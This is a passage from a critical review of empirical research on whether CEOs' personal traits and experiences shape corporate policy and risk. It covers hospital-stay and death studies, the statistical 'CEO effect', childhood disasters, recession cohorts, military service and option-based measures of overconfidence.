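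Poor results might put a CEO in hospital through stress, or lead one to schedule an operation while business is slow. Bennedsen and colleagues found similar effects when they used only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and when they used only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. A CEO might also leave hospital sooner if the firm is thriving, so the researchers predicted the length of each stay from how often Danes in general have long stays for the same condition. In a 2012 draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, this method gave an estimate about two and a half times as large, but much less precise.

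The Danish results of Bennedsen and colleagues seem to contradict those of Fee and colleagues, partly because the Danish study is mainly about performance, whereas the debate over style is about policy. A firm can lose money while its CEO is ill without anyone deciding to borrow more. But the two studies' outcomes overlap, since Fee and colleagues also found nothing unusual in profitability, and Bennedsen and colleagues found that investment fell.

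More importantly, studies of hospital stays compare a working CEO with an absent one, while studies of deaths compare one CEO with the next. Suppose any competent CEO adds three points to profitability while at work, and every CEO borrows exactly as much as the board wants. Profits would fall whenever a CEO went into hospital. After a death, profits would recover once the successor had settled in, and leverage wouldn't change. CEOs would matter a great deal to profits, but their traits would have no effect on risk.

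In their 2012 draft, Bennedsen and colleagues present the hospital results as support for the view that manager effects do not come entirely from what boards want. That is fair, because the results show that a CEO's work affects the firm, but they cannot show whether a bold CEO's work differs from a cautious one's.

The firms also differ. Those in the 2012 draft had average sales of about $25 million, and most Danish companies of this kind are private. In an earlier working paper, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that deaths of Danish CEOs and their immediate family members were associated with declines in firm performance. A small private firm may have nobody ready to take over. Within Denmark, the effects of hospital stays were large in family firms and in firms with no board. This fits the idea that CEOs matter more where they have more discretion, although such firms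 may also have fewer people who can stand in for the CEO.

Investment can also change after illness or bereavement when the CEO stays in charge. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) identified 60 US CEOs who remained in office after they became seriously ill, or after a close relative became seriously ill or died. Compared with similar firms, their companies cut R&D by 0.75% of assets and capital spending by 1.84% of assets, and paid more to shareholders. This is some of the better evidence that a CEO's private life can affect company policy, because the same person ran the firm before and after, so selection at the time of hiring cannot explain the change.

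But a change in circumstances caused the cuts, which Aktas and colleagues attribute to CEOs expecting to leave sooner, so we can learn little from them about lasting personality. Profitability and share returns also improved at these firms, the opposite of the Danish pattern. One possible reason is that the sample leaves out CEOs replaced within a year of the event, which excludes many of the worst illnesses.

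### How much of the CEO effect is chance

Strategy researchers have for decades estimated the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in firms' performance that is associated with who the CEO is. They control for year, industry and firm, then measure how much R-squared rises when they add a term for each CEO. Estimates have tended to fall near 15%.

In 2014 Fitza argued that most of the CEO effect is chance. If a firm happens to have three good years under one CEO, the model attributes them to the CEO. To measure how much was luck, Fitza replaced every firm's return on assets with a random number and ran the analysis again, 100 times. The CEO effect was 17.7% in the real data and averaged 13.3% in the random data. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

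Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and reported adjusted R-squared. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs as a group differ from one another. The older method instead gives each CEO a separate term, which can absorb noise.

| Estimate of the CEO effect | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
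| Fitza, R-squared | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, R-squared | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Quigley and Graffin are right on the narrow statistical point that Fitza subtracted too much for chance. The 11.0% in their random data follows from the number of terms in the model. They had 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 firms, so after giving each firm its own baseline, the model had 2,228 more terms with which to fit 20,348 annual results. Each term absorbs, on average, as much noise as one result contains, and 2,228 is 11% of 20,348. In real profits, however, a rough calculation from the variation their model leaves unexplained suggests that noise makes up only a little over half of the total. The CEO terms would then absorb about six percentage points by chance, leaving about 12 of the original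 18.

As with Bertrand and Schoar's manager effects, though, this correction does not account for runs of good and bad years. Scrambling executives' careers is a harder test than using random numbers because it keeps those runs in the data.

Quigley and Graffin accept that they have not dealt with luck that lasts a CEO's whole tenure, such as the recall of faulty ignition switches that Mary Barra inherited at General Motors. They argue that such luck should roughly cancel out over many CEOs, because it makes some average CEOs look distinctive and some distinctive CEOs look average. This is wrong for a measure of spread, because independent luck increases spread. Suppose half of all CEOs add two points to profitability and half subtract two, and luck independently adds or subtracts two more. A quarter of CEOs will appear to add four points, a quarter to subtract four, and half to do nothing.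 The variance, which is what the CEO effect measures, doubles from 4 to 8, and luck would cancel out only if it tended to favour bad CEOs.

The estimate also depends heavily on how researchers divide credit between CEOs and their firms and industries. When Quigley and Graffin entered CEOs into the older type of model before firms and industries, the CEO effect rose from 18.0% to 52.8%. Much of the difference in results between CEOs is also a difference between their firms, and researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether the CEO or the firm is responsible.

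The CEO effect also depends on which outcome is studied. *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?* estimates the CEO effect on ratings of corporate social responsibility at about 30%, with similar results in a sample of exogenous CEO changes. CEOs may have more freedom over social policy than over debt, which lenders and boards watch closely. A null result for leverage therefore doesn't prove that CEOs have no effect on other policies.

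### Predictions for unseen data

These estimates all describe how well a model fits data that researchers already have. In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead defined the CEO effect as how much information about the CEO, added to information about the firm, improves a model's predictions on data it was not trained on. They studied 1,245 firms and 1,779 CEOs over 20 years, mainly with gradient boosting, which builds a long series of simple decision rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They also tried close to 100 models with other algorithms and settings. Information about CEOs produced no substantive gain in accuracy.

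A model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. If a firm's profitability runs three points above its usual level during a CEO's first four years, a model of those years will attribute the three points to the CEO. But if the cause was a temporary rise in demand, adding three points to the forecast for the fifth year will make it less accurate than ignoring the CEO. Shimao and colleagues' result is what one would expect if much of the measured CEO effect were luck of this kind.

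This result is also compatible with CEOs having real effects. If a good CEO has already raised profits, the firm's recent accounts will show it, and knowing who the CEO is will add little to a forecast. The sample has only 1.4 CEOs per firm, so for long periods information about the firm and information about its CEO largely overlap. The test is stronger evidence against the practical usefulness of CEO data, because investors and regulators can also read the accounts and need to know what the CEO's characteristics would add.

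*Contextualized CEO Effect*, a newer study presented as a seminar paper by the China Europe International Business School, argues that text contains the useful information that ordinary data on CEOs miss. The study converts CEOs' biographies and descriptions of their firms' situations into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and trains neural networks on them. It reports that adding the text raises out-of-sample R-squared for firm performance by 3.54 percentage points, even when the model also controls for standard measures of CEO ability.

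The gain is modest. If the model explained 30% of the variation without the text and 33.54% with it, the typical error in its forecasts would shrink by about 2.6%. Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with the CEO, since the text describes the firm as well. Even a biography contains information about the firm, because large, established companies hire people with different careers from those who run start-ups. A more convincing test would compare a model given the text about the firm with one given the same text plus the biography.

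The text improved predictions more when the economy was uncertain and in heavily regulated industries. The study interprets this as a sign that CEOs are important risk managers. That is plausible, but the model predicts firm performance, and a CEO who raises average profits in a recession hasn't necessarily made profits less uncertain.

### Forecasts of risk

The forecasts from Shimao and colleagues and from the text study concern performance. There appears to be no comparable published test of whether information about CEOs improves out-of-sample forecasts of leverage, share-price volatility or earnings volatility. Coles and Li, and Schoar and colleagues, estimate manager effects on risk by fitting models to past data.

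The failure to forecast performance doesn't mean that forecasts of risk will also fail. Profits are hard to predict, and the noise in them may hide a CEO's influence. Leverage and volatility change more slowly, so a forecaster can predict them fairly well from last year's figures, but that leaves less for CEO data to improve.

Traits would probably improve forecasts only slightly. In Coles and Li's data, the measured features of managers accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in risk, and they would probably account for less in new data. The effects for individual managers are much larger, but they can't be estimated for a first-time CEO because there are no earlier results to use.

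A useful test would predict each firm's risk after a change of CEO from its past risk, size and industry, and then add the new CEO's traits to see whether the errors shrink. The years after a change matter most because the firm's recent accounts do not yet reflect the new CEO's decisions. Looking only at changes that followed a sudden death would be better still, although there may be too few to train a model.

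The closest existing evidence concerns firm failure, meaning bankruptcy, liquidation or forced removal from the stock exchange. Jenter and colleagues found that the share-price reaction to a CEO's sudden death gave some indication of whether the firm would fail within three years. Compared with similar firms, failure was 8.5 percentage points more common in the third of firms with the worst reactions and 5.7 points less common in the third with the best. The difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and only 12 of the 138 firms failed. The CEO's age, time in office and status as a founder did not predict which firms would survive. With so few failures, the study could easily have missed a link, but investors knew more about these CEOs than those basic facts.

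## Disasters, recessions and other early experiences

Events in an executive's youth offer another way to look for causes, because children don't choose whether a tornado hits their county. Adults' degrees, hobbies and, to some extent, employers are chosen, so they may only reflect a taste for risk the person already had. In *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) found that CEOs with moderate childhood exposure to natural disasters ran riskier firms than CEOs with none, while CEOs with extreme exposure ran safer ones.

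### Matching birthplaces to disasters

Bernile and colleagues began with the 6,804 people who between 1992 and 2012 led firms in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. They found a reliable date and place of birth for 2,102 of them. After dropping foreign-born CEOs and those with missing data, they were left with 1,508 CEOs and 8,533 annual observations of their firms.

For each CEO, they looked up the earthquakes, hurricanes, floods, fires and other disasters that struck the county of birth when the CEO was between 5 and 15. They divided each year's deaths by the county's population and averaged the result over the period. About 33% of the CEOs had no deaths from disasters in their county. The researchers classed the top tenth as having extreme exposure and the remaining 56% as having moderate exposure. They then estimated an equation of this form:

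*firm risk = firm effect + year effect + birth-year effect + birth-state effect + measured features of the firm and CEO + the birth county's long-run death rate + a × moderate + b × extreme + remainder*

Here *a* is the difference between CEOs with moderate exposure and CEOs with none, and *b* is the same difference for extreme exposure. The county's death rate from 1900 to 2010 matters because bold parents may choose to live in dangerous places and raise bold children. Suppose two CEOs of the same age come from equally flood-prone counties in the same state. A deadly flood hit one county when its future CEO was 8, and the other when its future CEO was 30. Their parents took the same risk, and only the timing of the flood differed.

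| Outcome | Sample average | Moderate exposure, compared with none | Extreme exposure, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 25% | +3.3 points | −3.5 points |
| Cash as a share of assets | 11% | −1.2 points | +2.2 points |
| Chance of announcing an acquisition in a year | 42% | +6.1 points | −8.1 points |
| Share-price volatility (annual) | 38.6% | +3.7 points | −3.6 points |
| Chance of filing for bankruptcy within a year | about 1% | +0.9 points | −1.5 points |

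All of these differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the bankruptcy figures can't be taken literally, because subtracting 1.5 percentage points from a 1% chance gives a negative probability. The other results form a consistent pattern. The CEOs also seem to have borrowed differently, rather than just inheriting different debts. For each dollar a firm needed to raise, CEOs with extreme exposure borrowed about 16 cents less than those with none.

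A rough calculation from the sizes of the three groups suggests that CEOs' disaster exposure accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in leverage between firms and 1.2% in volatility. The raw averages differ even less, with leverage at 26% for both the unexposed and the moderately exposed CEOs. Bernile and colleagues warn against comparing raw averages because the groups contain different generations. Still, a lender could infer very little about a firm's risk from its CEO's disaster history alone.

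### Chance, neighbours and residence

The researchers ran a placebo test 500 times, assigning each CEO a random birth county each time. Between 4% and 6% of the results were significant at the 5% level, about what chance should produce. This is much better than the result Jarosiewicz and Ross got when they scrambled managers' careers. The test kept each CEO's real years in office, so if slow drift in company policy were producing false effects, they should have appeared with random birth counties too. The test cannot show whether disaster-struck counties differed from others in some other way.

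Bernile and colleagues compared CEOs whose childhood county had a major disaster with CEOs who were children at the time in unaffected counties within 100 miles. Leverage was 5.4 points lower under the CEOs from the disaster counties, and volatility was 6.2 points lower. This is good evidence that major disasters make future CEOs more cautious. It doesn't test whether moderate exposure makes them bolder, because it doesn't compare moderate exposure with none.

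Even if disasters do cause the caution, it may come from economic hardship rather than from seeing people die, because a deadly flood also destroys homes and jobs. Deaths and economic damage had a correlation of 0.83 in the data, and Bernile and colleagues say they could not separate the two. They suggest that trauma may alter parts of the brain that later deal with financial risk, but a childhood spent short of money could also teach a person to avoid debt.

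Bernile and colleagues cite a 2014 working paper by Cronqvist and others that links testosterone exposure in the womb to financial risk-taking later in life. A child cannot remember anything from before birth, so such an effect would have to be biological or come from how others treated the child. Prenatal exposure to pollution is harder to treat as random, because housing near factories and waste sites is usually cheaper, so exposed children are more likely to grow up poor.

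The study also assumes that CEOs grew up where they were born. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *What Doesn’t Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, the researchers illustrate their result with Apple, which had no long-term debt during most of Steve Jobs's time as CEO and began to borrow after Tim Cook took over. According to the paper, disasters during the relevant years killed about 32 people in San Francisco, where Jobs was born, and about one in Mobile, Alabama, where Cook was born.

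This is a poor example. Jobs spent most of those years in Santa Clara County, and Cook grew up largely in Robertsdale, which is in the county next to Mobile. San Francisco had about 740,000 residents, so 32 deaths were roughly 0.004% of the population. The extreme group appears to begin at about 0.05%, which would put Jobs and Cook in the same moderate group.

If errors of this kind are random, they are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. Bernile and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only CEOs who received their Social Security number, usually at around age 15, in the state where they were born. The results were stronger for this group, which made up about three-quarters of the sample. This check detects moves between states but would miss a move within a state, such as Jobs's.

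### Cut-offs and older records

The choice of the top 10% of CEOs as the cut-off for extreme exposure has no basis in psychology, and researchers who try several cut-offs can keep the one that works best. Bernile and colleagues therefore reported results for other cut-offs. The difference in leverage grew from −3.5 to −4.9 points when they limited the extreme group to the top 5%, and shrank to −2.5 when they widened it to the top 15%. One would expect this if worse disasters make people more cautious. The difference in volatility, however, shrank to −1.4 points for the top 5% and was no longer significant.

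They also replaced the three groups with a smooth curve based on the death rate itself. Leverage still rose with exposure and then fell, but the coefficients imply a peak only about 1.4 points above the level for no exposure, less than half of the 3.3 points found for the moderate group. The peak is also close to where the extreme group begins, so CEOs just above that cutoff should have some of the highest leverage on the curve, yet they are classed among the most cautious in the three-group version. The data therefore give better evidence that leverage rises and then falls than of the exposure level at which it starts to fall.

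The disaster records for older CEOs are another weakness. The national disaster database begins in 1960, but nearly 90% of the observations concern CEOs born before 1955, who had turned 5 before it began. Bernile and colleagues filled the gap with government lists, historical records and web searches. They found 4,383 county-level cases of severe weather in the 60 years before 1960, compared with 233,547 in the 51 years from 1960. Many small disasters must be missing, so some CEOs in the "no exposure" group probably lived through one.

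Results are mixed for CEOs born before 1945, who supply more than half of the observations. Moderate exposure had no relation to their firms' leverage (−0.2 points), and extreme exposure had no significant relation to cash, acquisitions or volatility. But the difference in volatility for moderate exposure was larger among these CEOs (4.9 points) than in the full sample. That makes missing records a less likely explanation for the weak results, because blurring the line between moderate exposure and none should have weakened the volatility result too.

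### Adults whom boards still choose

People don't become CEOs at random, and firms don't hire them at random, even though childhood exposure to disasters may be random. About 67% of the CEOs had a fatal disaster in their birth county during the relevant years, compared with 68% expected for the general population. Disasters therefore don't seem to change how many people become CEOs, but they could still change which people do. For example, living through a hurricane might make timid children less likely to pursue business careers and bold children more likely.

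Selection by boards also remains possible, because the firm effects in the regression cannot remove a change in what the board wants.

Bernile and colleagues tried to limit this problem by looking at 85 CEO changes whose timing was unrelated to the firm's condition. In 41 of them, the new CEO belonged to a different exposure group. Volatility relative to the industry rose by 1.4 points when the new CEO came from a bolder group and fell by 3.1 points when the new CEO came from a more cautious one, a significant difference of 4.5 points. Leverage and acquisitions changed in the expected directions but narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, and the difference for cash was not significant.

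The researchers accept that the board still chose the successor. The 41 changes also come from the same sample as the main results, so they are not an independent test. They are useful evidence, though, because few studies of traits include any unplanned departures.

These results and the null result for debt that Fee and colleagues reported could both be correct if childhood disasters affect debt a little and other differences between CEOs add little more. The differences between exposure groups imply that disasters make CEOs' preferred leverage vary by only about two percentage points, too little for Fee and colleagues' study to detect reliably.

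### Bonds instead of bank loans

*How Early Trauma Shapes CEO Risk Appetite for Public Debt Versus Bank Debt*, a newer study by other researchers published in *The Financial Review* in July 2025, covers more than 2,000 US-born CEOs and over 3,500 annual observations of firms. Kaye reports in *CEOs who endured childhood disasters show greater appetite for risky debt* that firms led by CEOs exposed to disasters held 13.6% more public debt, such as bonds, and 19.3% less bank debt. Banks watch borrowers closely, while bondholders are scattered and find it harder to intervene. According to the study, these CEOs favor public debt because they value independence and tolerate risk.

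That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Only 11.7% of CEOs in the newer study counted as exposed, which is close to the 11% that Bernile and colleagues put in their extreme group and far below the two-thirds who had experienced any fatal disaster. The CEOs classed as risk-takers in the newer study therefore probably include many of the kind that Bernile and colleagues found to be cautious. Kaye also reports that CEOs who had lived through the worst disasters favoured public debt most.

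Both sets of numbers can be right if a preference for bonds isn't a sign of boldness. Bernile and colleagues found better credit ratings at firms whose CEOs had extreme exposure to disasters, and a firm with a good rating can sell bonds more easily. A cautious CEO could therefore keep the firm's debt low and still borrow mostly through bonds.

The newer study examines where firms borrow, not how much risk they take, so it does not replicate the earlier one. A replication would need to set the cut-offs in advance and apply them to different CEOs, such as those appointed after 2012 or those in another country.

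### Growing up in the Depression

Economic shocks are more closely related to CEOs' decisions than hurricanes are. Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011), in *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, found that CEOs who grew up in the Great Depression avoided debt and relied heavily on money their firms had generated. The study covers large US firms from 1980 to 1994. It counted CEOs born between 1920 and 1929 as having grown up in the Depression, and they made up 132 of the 343 CEOs in this part of the analysis.

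US firms can deduct interest from their taxable profits. Malmendier and colleagues measured how much more interest a firm could have paid before the tax saving on each extra dollar began to shrink. CEOs from the Depression cohort left more of this saving unused. They didn't issue more shares instead, which fits a general distrust of outside finance better than a specific fear of debt.

The weakness of the design is that it treats everyone born in the same decade as having had the same experience. Unlike a disaster study, which can compare people of the same age from different counties, a cohort study can only compare generations, which differ in many other ways. Bertrand and Schoar found that leverage tends to be higher under CEOs born later. If each generation of CEOs was a little more comfortable with debt than the last, those born in the 1920s would look cautious next to younger CEOs even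 if the Depression had no effect on them. The comparison group also includes CEOs born before 1920, who lived through the Depression as teenagers or young adults.

A 2004 study by Graham and Narasimhan suggests that an experience need not come early in life to affect an executive's decisions. Firms whose presidents were already in charge when the Depression struck reduced their debt afterwards, then increased it in the 1940s once those presidents had left.

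### Starting work in a recession

In their working paper *Shaped by Booms and Busts* (2011, revised 2017), Schoar and Zuo argue that the start of a career matters more than childhood. They studied 4,152 CEOs of US firms and compared those who turned 24 in a recession year with others who had run the same firm. They used the year of the 24th birthday rather than the year each CEO started work because people can delay looking for work when jobs are scarce. The measure is rough, since only about a fifth of the CEOs whose careers they traced took their first job at 24.

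"Recession CEOs" ran their firms more conservatively. Their firms had lower leverage, spent less on R&D and on plant and equipment, kept overhead costs down, and had less volatile share prices. Return on assets was no different. The lower volatility is the best evidence about risk, because R&D spending measures risk poorly. The other results could reflect thrift as much as caution, since a manager who learned to save money in a bad year might cut overheads and borrowing without thinking about risk.

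Schoar and Zuo traced part of the effect to the CEO's first job. People who started in a recession were more likely to begin at a private firm or a smaller public one, and less likely to begin at one of the ten firms best known for producing CEOs. They later became CEOs about a year and a half sooner, but at firms about 20% smaller. Controlling for the first job shrank the career differences by 20% to 50%, which leaves at least half of the recession effect on careers unexplained.

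Schoar and Zuo also say that the Depression study had too few CEOs to separate the effect of growing up in bad times from that of starting work in them. That is true, but their own explanation, starting work in a recession, doesn't fit the Depression cohort well. People born from 1920 to 1929 turned 24 between 1944 and 1953, and by Schoar and Zuo's definition only two of those ten years, 1945 and 1949, were recession years. That share is close to the 21% of CEOs in their sample who started in a recession. If the Depression cohort really was more cautious, the timing of its first jobs was probably not the reason.

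The recession study has a similar cohort problem. Everyone who turned 24 in the same year has the same exposure, so thousands of CEOs provide evidence from only about ten recessions. Schoar and Zuo compare people born in the same decade, which removes slow changes between generations. But if people who turned 24 in, say, 1970 and 1975 were unusual for some other reason, adding more CEOs from those years would not separate that reason from the effect of the recessions.

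Boards may still be selecting CEOs who suit the firm, and Schoar and Zuo say their estimates probably combine the CEO's influence with the firm's needs. They found no significant change in policy in the year before a recession CEO arrived. *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?* (2016) examines share prices across 2,249 changes of CEO. Shares rose 1.19% relative to the industry when a recession CEO replaced someone who had started in better times, compared with 0.10% when neither CEO had started in a recession.

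Schoar and Zuo conclude that investors value this style and that it is in short supply, because hiring a recession CEO would not be news if any firm could do it. But investors may also have taken the appointment as a sign that the board had decided to cut costs. In that case, the share price would rise even if another CEO could have carried out the same plan.

### Two opposite results for military service

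Two studies of American CEOs produced different results on military service, which makes it a useful check on this line of research. Malmendier and colleagues had information on 285 CEOs, of whom 64 had served. Firms had higher market leverage (debt relative to the company's market value) under veterans than under the same firms' other CEOs, and the difference was greatest for veterans of the Second World War. Their explanation is that service, especially in combat, makes people more aggressive and more tolerant of risk.

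Firms run by veterans invested less, spent less on R&D and had slightly lower leverage than other firms, according to *Military CEOs* (2014), Benmelech and Frydman's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance of their study, published in a journal in 2015. They found no effect on acquisitions or dividends, and call the evidence on policy "suggestive but not conclusive". Veterans were also significantly less likely to be involved in corporate fraud, which fits the idea that military service teaches people to follow rules.

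The studies may disagree partly because they cover different generations of veterans. Malmendier and colleagues' sample ends in 1994, and their strongest result concerns veterans of the Second World War. Benmelech and Frydman's data continue to 2006, by which time nearly all of those veterans had retired. Later veterans were more likely to have volunteered or served in peacetime, and they may have learned something quite different from their service than people who were drafted and sent into battle.

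The result may also depend on how debt is measured. Malmendier and colleagues found that firms run by military CEOs had worse operating performance, so some of their higher market leverage could reflect weaker share prices rather than new borrowing. The simple correlation between military service and leverage in their data was not significant.

Malmendier and colleagues also seem to have undercounted veterans. They relied on entries in business directories such as *Who's Who in Finance and Industry*, where many veterans evidently didn't mention their service. They recorded military service in 22% of their annual observations. But 40% of the observations in their main sample concern CEOs born in the 1920s, and roughly three-quarters of American men of that generation served, so that generation alone should have produced a figure of about 30%.

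This weakens the study's best argument for causation. Malmendier and colleagues point out that the draft left men little choice about serving in the Second World War, which reduces the risk that bold people selected themselves into the army. But each CEO could choose, decades later, whether to list his service. The higher leverage may therefore come from CEOs who like to present themselves as former soldiers, and veterans who didn't list their service are in the comparison group.

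There are psychological reasons to think military service might make people either bolder or more careful, so researchers could explain either result after the fact. The disaster study suggests a more demanding prediction. If moderate danger makes people bold and extreme danger makes them cautious, veterans whose units suffered few casualties should run riskier firms than veterans whose units suffered many. Researchers could test this with unit records, but not with service dates alone.

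## Overconfidence inferred from unexercised stock options

What CEOs do with their own money is more direct evidence of their current beliefs than childhood disasters or military service. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate proposed that CEOs who leave too much of their wealth tied to the company's share price probably expect too much of the company. Their measure became the most common way to study overconfidence in corporate finance.

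### The 40% rule

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Companies usually set this at the market price on the day they grant the option. If the strike price is $100 and the share now trades at $140, the option is 40% "in the money", and the holder could make $40 by exercising it and selling the share at once. Executives' options typically last ten years, and executives can exercise all of them after about four (Malmendier and Tate, 2015, *Behavioral CEOs*).

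Unlike ordinary investors, executives have a reason to exercise their options early. They can't sell the options or bet against the company's shares, and their pay and reputation also depend on the company. A cautious executive should therefore exercise when a large gain is available and spread the money across other investments.

Malmendier and Tate classify a CEO as overconfident, or a "Longholder", if the CEO ever kept an option into its last year even though it was at least 40% in the money at the start of that year. The threshold comes from a model of a fairly risk-averse executive with 67% of their wealth in company stock.

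Suppose a CEO has options on 100,000 shares with a strike price of $100, and the stock trades at $150 a year before the options expire. The options are 50% in the money, and exercising them would bring in $5 million before tax. A CEO who keeps the options is classified as a Longholder. If the stock then falls by 27% to $110, the options are worth $1 million, a loss of 80%. If it rises by 27% to $190, they are worth $9 million. The same $5 million in an index fund would gain or lose only about $1.3 million if the fund moved by 27%.

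The exact threshold matters little, because the median option that CEOs held into its last year was 253% in the money. Malmendier and Tate also used two other measures. "Holder 67" identifies CEOs who failed to exercise options that were at least 67% in the money about five years before expiry, and "Net Buyer" identifies those who kept buying their company's stock. If all three measured one trait, they should correlate fairly well, but Holder 67 has a correlation of 0.25 with Longholder and only 0.06 with Net Buyer.

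### Investment that follows the firm's cash

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004; journal version 2005), Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Their theory implies that investment depends more on how much cash the firm has when the CEO is overconfident, but not that overconfident CEOs always invest too much.

Suppose a company that invests *I* million dollars gets back 20√*I* million. A rational CEO stops investing when the last dollar brings back one dollar, which happens at $100 million. A CEO who overestimates returns by 20% wants to invest $144 million. If the firm has that much in cash and safe borrowing, this CEO will invest the full amount. If it has only $110 million, the rest must come from selling new shares, which the CEO thinks investors undervalue. The CEO will then invest less than $144 million, but would invest more if the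 firm had more cash. The rational CEO invests $100 million in both cases.

The data fitted this prediction. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under Holder 67 CEOs than under CEOs who had similar options and exercised them earlier. The comparison included 113 CEOs, 58 of whom held their options late. With the Longholder measure, the difference was significant only in the fifth of firms that depended most on selling shares.

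In 2015 Malmendier and Tate repeated the analysis on 2,341 firms, with data from 1996 to 2012, and found a modest effect. When the previous year's cash flow rose by one standard deviation, investment rose by 8% of a standard deviation more under overconfident CEOs than under others. Using the previous year's cash flow is sensible because the money arrives before the decision to spend it. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when they measured cash flow and investment in the same year, as the original study had.

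Two versions of the Longholder measure, built from databases that should have produced the same results, had a correlation of only 0.56. The second version showed no significant effect in the recession years it covered.

A sudden rise in borrowing costs in 2007 provided a cleaner test, because no single CEO caused it. Among firms with a lot of debt due in 2008, those with overconfident CEOs cut investment more. Malmendier and Tate reported eight estimates, using samples of 32 to 95 firms. All eight had the predicted sign, but only one was significant at the 5% level.

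Even a solid result here would be weak evidence about firm risk. A company that cuts investment when it is short of money may become safer as a result. Malmendier and Tate cite research in which overconfident CEOs paid smaller dividends, apparently to build up cash, and chose debt over new shares when they needed outside money. Their firms could therefore hold more cash, which lowers risk, but also carry more debt, which raises it.

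### More acquisitions, and worse received

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007; published in a journal in 2008) used 394 firms from the same data and counted only purchases worth at least 5% of the buyer's value. Longholders made an acquisition in 108 of 662 firm-years (16%), and other CEOs in 343 of 3,249 (11%). Longholders' odds of making an acquisition in a given year were therefore 65% higher, and their probability about 55% higher. The difference remained when the paper compared CEOs of the same firm.

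The Longholder label covers all of a CEO's years in the data, including those before the CEO held any option too long, so nobody could have used it to forecast. When Malmendier and Tate counted only the years after a CEO first qualified, the odds were 48% higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Holder 67, which in this study also uses only past behaviour, gave a stronger result, with odds 62% higher.

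Over the three days around an acquisition announcement, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market if the CEO was a Longholder and by 0.12% otherwise. The gap grew to 1.1 percentage points after Malmendier and Tate controlled for how the buyer paid and for other features of the deal and firm. They conclude that overconfident CEOs overestimate what they can do with another company and so pay too much for it.

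Lower firm value does not necessarily mean higher risk. Longholders were especially likely to buy companies in other industries, with odds about two and a half times those of other CEOs, and such purchases can make a firm's total income steadier. The theory also predicts that the effect will be clearest in firms with plenty of cash. Longholders' odds were 97% higher than other CEOs' in those firms and 55% higher elsewhere, but the difference between the two groups of firms was not significant.

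### Share volatility and innovation

*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) provides the most direct evidence on risk. It found that overconfident CEOs took on riskier projects and produced more patents from 1993 to 2003. Hirshleifer and colleagues' working paper also reported that these CEOs' firms had more volatile share returns, but not lower sales, profitability or market value relative to assets.

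The volatility result is fragile. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh's (2012) *Internet Appendix for "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?"* reports that the result lost significance when they required a CEO to hold options late twice instead of once, and again when they measured overconfidence two years before volatility instead of one. Controlling for five years of past share returns also weakened the results for the option-based measure. The researchers argue that this control is too strict because past returns can include investors' reaction to the CEO's appointment. The results were significant again when they kept only CEOs with at least five years in office.

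Past returns matter because Hirshleifer and colleagues had no data on individual option grants. They had to estimate how far a CEO's options were in the money on average, and that estimate depends heavily on how the share has performed. Volatility could also cause late exercise. Malmendier and Tate note that an option is worth more when the share price swings widely, which gives its holder a reason to wait. They could control for volatility in their study of acquisitions, but a study that treats volatility as the outcome can't.

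The evidence on innovation is stronger, but only in some industries. In one version of the analysis, overconfident CEOs' firms obtained about 17% more patents than other firms in innovative industries, but no more in other industries. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) studied 627 CEOs at 290 firms from 1980 to 1994. The arrival of an overconfident CEO was associated with a 25% to 35% increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Like R&D spending, patents are only an indirect measure of firm risk.

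Selection could explain much of this, since a board that wants new products may look for a confident CEO. Hirshleifer and colleagues reply that the link with innovation remained when they excluded CEOs who had not been at the firm long. This only partly addresses the concern about selection, because a firm that was innovative when it hired its CEO ten years ago is probably still innovative.

### Banks before and during financial crises

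Ordinary volatility may be a poor guide to rare, severe losses. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016) examined such losses in *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, using data on banks from 1994 to 2009. Banks with overconfident CEOs were more likely than others to loosen lending standards and increase leverage before a crisis. During crisis years, their loan defaults generally rose more and their profits and share prices fell more, and they were more likely to fail or replace the CEO.

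This is the option-based result that matters most for the question of severe losses. The order of events fits the theory, and failure is a better measure of danger than R&D or acquisitions. But crises are few, so, as in the studies of recessions, the sample provides less independent evidence than would normally be expected from one so large. A lending boom also raises the share prices of the banks that lend most freely, which leaves their CEOs with more options deep in the money and more chances to be classified as overconfident.

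### Other reasons to keep an option

CEOs may hold options because they have inside information that the share price is about to rise, in which case late exercisers should beat the market. Malmendier and Tate found that CEOs who held past the 67% threshold beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time. Some of these CEOs had lost money by waiting at least once, so they evidently had no useful inside information, yet investment followed cash flow just as closely under them.

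On average, Longholders did about as well as the index. This is good evidence against inside information as the main explanation, although a CEO can have good information and still be unlucky. It is weaker evidence for overconfidence, because people who expect too much should be disappointed. Malmendier and Tate's estimates of how much Longholders lost by waiting an extra year were not statistically significant.

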